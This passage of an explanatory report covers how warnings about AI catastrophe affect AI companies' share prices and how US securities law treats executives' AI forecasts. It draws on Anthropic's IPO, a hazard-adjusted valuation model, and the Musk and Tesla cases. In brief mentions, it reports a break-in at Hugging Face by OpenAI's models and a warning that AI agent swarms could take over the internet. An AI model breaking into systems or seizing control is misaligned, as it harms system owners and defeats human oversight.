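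Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, thought the warnings could wreck Anthropic's IPO. He compared the company to the cigarette maker Philip Morris selling shares while knowing that its product kills. Duprey's *Chamath Palihapitiya* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that Anthropic would have to either disown its researchers or admit their fears. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest IPO on record. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at the end of the first day at about $1.75 trillion. Reports in September had suggested $2 trillion or more. It is unclear whether the warnings lowered the price, because investors had also learned more about Anthropic's finances by then.

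### OpenAI's decision to wait

Altman gave safety as one reason for OpenAI not to go public in 2026. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," he said in an interview quoted by ThePrint. If warnings reliably raised share prices, a company that had just issued warnings would instead want to sell shares quickly.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay its IPO, though safety would be a more flattering explanation. Its annualised revenue was about $40 billion in August, compared with more than $65 billion for Anthropic, and 虎嗅网 puts OpenAI's net loss for 2025 at $38.5 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* argued in July that going public then could have meant a disappointing valuation.

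However, Altman had given a similar reason when OpenAI was the clear leader. In June 2023 he said the company would stay private because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). He probably believes the safety argument, but he has never had to act on it when going public was commercially attractive.

### What believing the danger does to a price

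A company whose yearly cash flow C grows at a rate g forever is worth C/(r − g) to investors who require a return r. With a required return of 8% and growth of 3%, the company is worth 20 times its yearly cash flow.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe ends all payments within ten years. If the danger is constant, it has a yearly hazard rate h, the rate at which catastrophe strikes a world that has survived so far. The chance of surviving ten years is e^(−10h). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives a hazard rate of about 2.2% a year, which has the same effect as a higher required return:

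Value = C/(r + h − g) = C/(0.08 + 0.022 − 0.03) ≈ 13.8 × C

An investor who believed in the danger and expected no extra profit from AI would therefore pay 31% less.

| Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Yearly hazard | Value at 3% growth | Value at 5.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 times cash | 40 times cash |
| 5% | 0.5% | 18.1 | 33.2 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 16.5 | 28.1 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 13.8 | 21.1 |

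The faster-growing company loses 47% of its value at a 20% risk, because more of its profits are expected far in the future, and a catastrophe could prevent them. Most AI companies are of this kind. The loss would be smaller if the hazard disappeared after ten years. The company growing at 3% would then fall 16% in value, to 16.8 times its cash.

Human extinction would end every company's profits, so investors can't avoid the loss by moving their money from AI shares to other shares. Investors who believe the warnings could sensibly save less and spend more now, which would lower the price of all long-lived investments, not just AI shares. This is one reason warnings of extinction may have little visible effect on AI companies in particular.

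Smaller disasters can hurt one company much more than others. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Axios, 2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he worried far less about extinction than about operational or security failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company and dilute their shares.

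### How a warning can still raise the price

The calculation holds expected profits fixed, but a warning can change them. To make up for a 20% risk over ten years, investors would have to expect 45% more cash every year, or growth of about 5.2% a year instead of 3%. If they expected more than that, the price would rise even if they fully believed the warning.

Investors who ignore the danger need much less persuading. If a warning convinces them only that the product is better than they thought, and they therefore expect 10% more cash, the price rises by 10%. Some professional investors seem to ignore it. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said "No" when asked whether he cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence suggested that the danger could even help sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

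Anthropic has warned about AI for years, both when models were weak and when they were strong, so investors learn little about capability from another general warning. They learn much more from a specific incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but an incident like that also shows that the developer may not be able to control its models.

### Research on catastrophe and asset prices

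Some AI disasters could make AI shares more valuable. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which AI suddenly makes the economy 50% larger but halves the portion that ordinary households receive, so their spending falls by 25%. AI companies' dividends rise at the same time. Households therefore buy AI shares partly as insurance, since an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to them after the fall as before it.

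In the model, each such event also has some chance of causing extinction, which would make the insurance useless.

| Assumption | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly chance of the event, no extinction | 26.5 times dividends | 13.3 times |
| Same chance, and 20% of events cause extinction | 20.5 times | 12.0 times |

Adding the risk of extinction lowers the value of AI shares by 23% and of other shares by 10%. AI shares lose more because much of their value comes from a period of upheaval, which is also when extinction might occur. A warning about lost jobs could therefore raise the price of AI shares, while a warning about extinction lowers it.

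The numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't measure real investors' beliefs. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, chose the assumptions and had AI agents write most of the paper. He identifies an error in a later result, on whether households would block AI, but not in these calculations. The insurance premium also depends on households being unable to buy shares in private AI companies, so it should shrink as companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic go public.

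*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sets out two conditions for AI risk to affect share prices across the market. The risk must affect many companies at once, so that investors can't avoid it by owning a variety of shares. It must also change either the profits investors expect or the returns they require. The paper cites earlier research on tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, whose shares earn higher returns partly because some institutions refuse to own them. If large funds refused to own AI companies on moral grounds, those companies' shares could also be cheaper, even if the funds' managers never estimated the danger.

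Interest rates provide a broader test. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, as do people who expect AI to make them rich, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. In a standard model, a 2.2% yearly risk of death adds about 2.2 percentage points to the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used this argument against early AGI. It argued that real interest rates in the United States in May 2023, 1.2% over one year and 1.6% over thirty, were incompatible with AGI within 20 years. If all savers had believed in a constant 2.2% hazard, the thirty-year rate would have been below zero without that belief. Most savers in 2023 therefore probably did not expect catastrophe, but most had probably not considered the question, so this is little evidence of whether they were right.

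### The market in September 2026

On 9 September, with Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate in the news, Nvidia's shares fell 1.4%. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*, concluded that AI shares had "barely blinked". He has owned Nvidia shares for over 15 years, which gives him a financial interest in the question, but a fall of that size is ordinary for the stock.

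Three days later, on a Saturday, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman and Musk supported him, and on Monday shares linked to AI fell around the world.

| Company | What it does | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −3.4% |
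| ASML | Makes machines for producing chips | −7.3% |
| SoftBank | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | −10% |
| Alphabet | Builds AI and data centres | Almost +2% (morning) |
| Microsoft | Builds data centres | +1.6% (morning) |
| Meta | Builds AI and data centres | +1.4% (morning) |

The fall cost Nvidia $176.6 billion of market value (第一财经, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股*, 2026). The SoftBank figure comes from 凤凰网科技, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), and the morning prices come from Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

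The split suggests that investors were thinking about spending on data centres rather than extinction. Extinction would hurt Microsoft as much as Nvidia, so fear of it would not explain why one rose and the other fell. Gil Luria of DA Davidson told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building and profit from the data centres they already had, while chipmakers would lose orders. The analyst Dan Ives thought Meta and others could use a slowdown to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

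Other news also moved prices that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. The Nasdaq index fell 0.56%. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index, about 1.1 percentage points of its fall came from the general market and 2.2 from other causes.

Nvidia had also lost about 5% in the four trading days before Amodei's essay appeared. Part of that drop could be a delayed response to the extinction warnings, or investors may have sold for unrelated reasons after a sharp rise in late August.

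Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the warnings, were both private, so none of this evidence directly measures their value. SoftBank is the nearest substitute for OpenAI, and its shares fell 10%, whereas successful marketing would have raised them. But SoftBank owns many other technology investments, and its investors were reacting to a possible slowdown as well as to the danger behind it.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

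Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so researchers could test its warnings the same way as Musk's forecasts, by comparing its share price with its rivals' just after each warning and again months later. They would have to leave out warnings that came with a call for regulation, because the call alone could move the price. If Anthropic's shares repeatedly gained on its rivals' and kept the gain, its warnings would be raising its value.

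An experiment could separate the effect of fear on a company's value from the effect of admiration. Researchers could give professional investors the same description of an AI company, add a warning of extinction to a random half of the copies, and ask what they would pay for a share. They could also ask separately about the company's future sales and the chance of disaster, to see which belief the warning had changed.

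A single fortnight containing both a warning and a share sale is too little evidence to judge whether a company times its warnings to raise money. If a company publishes a warning every month, every share sale will fall within about two weeks of one by chance. A useful study would list all of a company's warnings and check whether they became more frequent before it raised money than after it discovered a dangerous ability in a model.

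Motives are harder to establish, and private records would be the best evidence. If executives publicly gave a 20% chance of catastrophe but used 1% in their internal plans, the charge that their warnings are marketing would be largely right. It would be largely wrong if their private estimates matched their public ones and they delayed profitable models because of the risk, even if the warnings had also raised the share price.

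## What may an executive tell investors about future AI?

An executive may give investors a very optimistic date for future AI if the executive honestly believes it, but lying to them about what a product can do today is illegal. US law protects forecasts strongly, but less so when a company first sells shares to the public, as SpaceX did in June 2026.

### What investors have to prove

The main rule against securities fraud is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers both public and private companies. To win damages under it, investors generally have to prove four things:

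- The statement was false, or it misled people because the speaker left something out.
- It was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.
- The speaker knew it was misleading or was extremely reckless about it.
- Investors relied on it when they traded, and lost money because of it.

The SEC can also sue, and it doesn't have to show that anybody lost money.

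How hard it is to prove that a statement was false depends on what kind of statement it is.

| Statement | Kind | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools | Fact | A different true score |
| AGI will arrive in 2026 | Opinion about the future | Musk did not believe it, or he hid facts that undercut it |
| Grok 5 will be "crushingly good" | Vague boast | Almost nothing, because no reasonable investor relies on it |

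The Supreme Court set out the rule for opinions in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare. An opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker leaves out facts that conflict with what investors would assume about the basis for the opinion. A chief executive who predicts AGI by June without mentioning that the company's engineers have all called that impossible could be liable for that omission.

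### The safe harbour for forecasts

In 1995 Congress gave forecasts extra protection, partly because companies feared being sued whenever they missed one. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* gives a company two separate defences. The first applies if the company identified the statement as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. The second applies if investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

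Because either defence is enough, many courts protect a forecast with proper warnings whatever the speaker believed. Critics call this a licence to lie. Supporters reply that investors had fair warning, and that otherwise every missed target could lead to a trial about what an executive was thinking. The warnings must still be honest, and courts have rejected those that said something "may" happen when it already had.

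For spoken forecasts, the first defence requires a brief oral caution and a reference to a written document that lists the risks. Executives seldom give such warnings on podcasts, but if Musk leaves them out, he can still use the second defence. The safe harbour also creates no duty to update a forecast, so it does not require Musk to announce that he no longer believes a date he gave earlier.

The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring an enforcement action. It covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC, and a company can lose it for three years after certain government orders over securities fraud.

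### Why SpaceX's IPO was different

Congress excluded statements made in connection with an IPO from the safe harbour, because investors at that stage have no history of public reports to compare with a company's promises. SpaceX therefore could not use the safe harbour for its prospectus. It also lacked that protection when Musk made his forecasts at Davos in January 2026, because it was still private. His forecasts since the IPO can qualify.

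The rules for a prospectus are also stricter. Under a 1933 law, buyers can recover losses caused by a material false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They generally can't recover more than the share price's fall below the offering price. In early December SpaceX traded close to its $135 offering price, so IPO buyers would have had little to recover.

SpaceX could still use an older, judge-made defence called "bespeaks caution", which also protects forecasts that come with adequate warnings. Unlike the statute, it covers private companies as well as public ones, according to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). This gave SpaceX a strong reason to describe its risks in detail, which it did over almost 40 pages.

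Warnings about the future don't excuse a company for hiding what has already happened. In a case covered by Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Court Revives Investor Suit Over Post-IPO Selloff*, investors say the trading app Robinhood went public without disclosing that its latest results were worse than the last ones it had reported. Two of three appeals judges let the case continue. One explained that disclosing the difference would have revealed results without requiring speculation about the future.

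Other SEC rules, called gun-jumping rules, restrict what a company can tell the public while it prepares an IPO. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome changes to them, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Looser rules could let executives promote their forecasts more freely at a time when the safe harbour doesn't apply.

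SpaceX has also made it harder for shareholders to sue. Its bylaws send disputes to a Texas business court or, if that court can't hear them, to arbitration. They rule out juries and class actions, in which many investors sue together. An investor who lost $20 on each of 50 shares has $1,000 at stake, much less than a lawsuit costs, but in a class action 100,000 such investors could sue for $100 million. Shareholders who want to sue Musk or other managers on the company's behalf need 3% of its shares, worth about $54 billion in early December. According to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers expect court challenges to the ban on class actions and think the ban could leave SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

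### Two descriptions of the same plan

Musk describes data centres in orbit very differently from SpaceX's lawyers. His remarks below come from Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), and the lawyers' warnings come from the June prospectus.

| Question | Musk in early 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Will it work? | "A no-brainer" | The technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable |
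| When? | Cheapest place for AI within two to three years | First satellites possibly in 2028, but the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine" |
| Is it necessary? | "Obviously the only way to scale" | Data centres on Earth may be enough if demand for AI grows more slowly |

The warning became stronger as the IPO approached. In the draft that Reuters saw in April, SpaceX said its plans for orbit, the Moon and other planets involved "unproven technologies". By June it had added "technologies that do not exist". National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) explains that companies often revise a confidential draft after receiving SEC comments or reconsidering what investors need to know. The change therefore does not show that SpaceX had become more pessimistic.

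Both descriptions can be sincere. Someone who gives a plan a 70% chance of success can call it a good idea and also warn that it may fail. But the warning gives no probability, so although it protects SpaceX, investors can't use it to work out how much to discount Musk's date.

SpaceX is similarly cautious about AI itself. It warned that the output of its AI "may be flawed, insufficient, of poor quality", and that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry "heightened risks", including explicit images made without consent. It also disclosed investigations into whether people had used its AI to make sexual images of children. Its list of risks mainly covers dangers that could leave SpaceX with lawsuits, fines or fewer customers. It does not include human extinction, although Musk had put the chance of that at 10 to 20%.

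SpaceX also told investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk, who "does not devote his full time and attention to our businesses". It has no life insurance on him. It added that his statements, even those not about SpaceX, could raise or lower its share price.

### "Funding secured" and Twitter

The most serious cases against Musk over his posts concern the present or the recent past. When he wrote in August 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, he was making a claim about the present. The SEC said this was untrue because he had not agreed on even the basic terms with any investor. Musk and Tesla settled in September 2018 without admitting or denying the charges, and each paid $20 million. Musk also stepped down as Tesla's chairman for at least three years and agreed to let the company check certain posts in advance. He later tried to end these checks, but in 2024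 the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal.

In 2023, Tesla investors lost their own suit over the same posts. Although the judge had found the claim about funding false, the jury decided that the posts were not materially false, perhaps because Musk really was considering a buyout. An appeals court left the verdict in place in November 2024, according to Mealey's *Panel Upholds Denial Of Tesla Investor's Motion For New Trial* (2024).

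Musk lost a later case over his purchase of Twitter. In May 2022, after agreeing to buy the company for $44 billion, he posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold". Shareholders who sold after the share price fell accused him of trying to lower it so that he could renegotiate or abandon the deal. In March 2026 a jury found that this post and another had misled investors, but it cleared him over a podcast remark and rejected the claim that he had schemed to defraud them, according to OPB's *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026). The shareholders' lawyers put the damages at about $2.1 billion. The D&O Diary's *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors* (2026) notes that such cases rarely reach a jury. The trial judge has since upheld the verdict, according to The Next Web's *Judge upholds the verdict that Musk defrauded Twitter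 investors*.

### Investors and Tesla's missed dates

Investors have done much worse when they sued over forecasts. In 2017 Tesla said it was "on track" to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it missed the target badly. Shareholders argued that "on track" described the factory's condition at the time. Teslarati's *Tesla Model 3 production lawsuit definitively dumped in appeals court* reported that they lost on appeal. The court treated "on track" as part of the forecast, so the safe harbour covered it.

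A second group of shareholders sued over what Musk said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge first dismissed their case in 2024, and an appeals court agreed in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The court considered three kinds of statement:

- **Safety:** Musk had not said that the software drove more safely than a person. Tesla required "a fully attentive driver", so he was comparing drivers who had the software with drivers who did not.
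- **Capability:** Musk called the system "capable of zero intervention drives", but he also said that he still had to intervene.
- **Dates:** At least four of the eight forecasts were clearly opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved them. They had not shown that the others were false when he made them either.

The investors also failed to show that Musk meant to deceive them. He was closely involved in the engineering, but they could not identify anything he had learned that contradicted his forecasts. He had received about $39.4 billion from selling Tesla shares, according to Insurance Journal (2024), but the judges gave the sales little weight because he sold after the bad news had come out and needed cash to buy Twitter. Tesla's warnings that the technology might take longer than planned also counted in his favour.

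This standard is hard to meet. To avoid dismissal, investors must present facts that make deception at least as likely as any innocent explanation, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. A long run of missed dates isn't enough, because a sincere but overly optimistic executive could also have predicted self-driving cars every year from 2019 to 2023. An email in which Musk admitted that he expected to miss a date would be evidence of deception, but investors would normally need a whistleblower to get it.

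The court refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026). Its decision does not bind other courts as precedent and left open whether Tesla's 2018 settlement had disqualified the company from the safe harbour for three years. *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026) reported that in April Tesla asked a court to dismiss another investor suit over self-driving, calling its allegations "nearly identical".

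### California and the names of Tesla's software

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was more successful against Tesla because it challenged how the company described cars it was already selling. In 2022 it accused Tesla of false advertising for using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025, two weeks after the investors lost their appeal, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names were misleading. The judge reasoned that a buyer would expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to drive without a driver's constant attention, which it could not do.

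Tesla's instructions to drivers had helped it against the investors, but they were not enough to defend the names in the DMV case. The investors had to show that Musk intentionally misled the market, whereas the DMV had to show only that the advertising was likely to mislead car buyers. The judge recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV first gave Tesla time to change its marketing, then dropped the suspension in February 2026 because Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in California. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding against it.

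California car buyers have also sued Tesla, saying it falsely claimed on its website that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order letting them sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was true. Shareholders can often avoid this problem of proof, because courts may presume that a false public statement affected the price everyone paid.

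### False claims to use AI

The SEC has had more success against companies that lied about their current use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle such charges. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to help its AI choose investments, but it had not built that ability. In January 2025 the restaurant technology company Presto settled over claims about its AI for taking drive-through orders. It had said the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people were helping with most orders.

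In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors say that workers overseas completed them by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero. Anyone with the company's records could check that rate without deciding what counts as AGI.

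### Why a missed AGI date is a weak case

A SpaceX shareholder who sued in January over Musk's forecast of AGI in 2026 would first have to show what Musk meant by AGI and that it had not arrived. Being wrong would not make the forecast a lie, and Musk's heavy spending on AI is consistent with his having believed it. The shareholder would also have to show that the forecast had raised the share price and that its failure had lowered it. That would be difficult because investors already knew his record and did not learn on any single day that this forecast was wrong.

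Suppose instead that SpaceX announced that Grok had completed 60% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index when the real figure was 20%. The test results would prove that the statement was false when SpaceX made it. If the shares fell when the true figure came out, investors could estimate their losses. They might still have to prove intent, but they could try to find out which employees had seen the real score and who had changed it.

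Musk's post in November that superintelligence "has arrived" falls between these two cases. It is about the present, but he did not define the word or connect it to a SpaceX product, so a court would probably treat it as opinion or boasting. If he had named Grok and a test it had passed, the claim would have been more useful to investors and riskier for him. Executives therefore have a legal reason to be vague about what their AI can do, which makes their claims harder to check.
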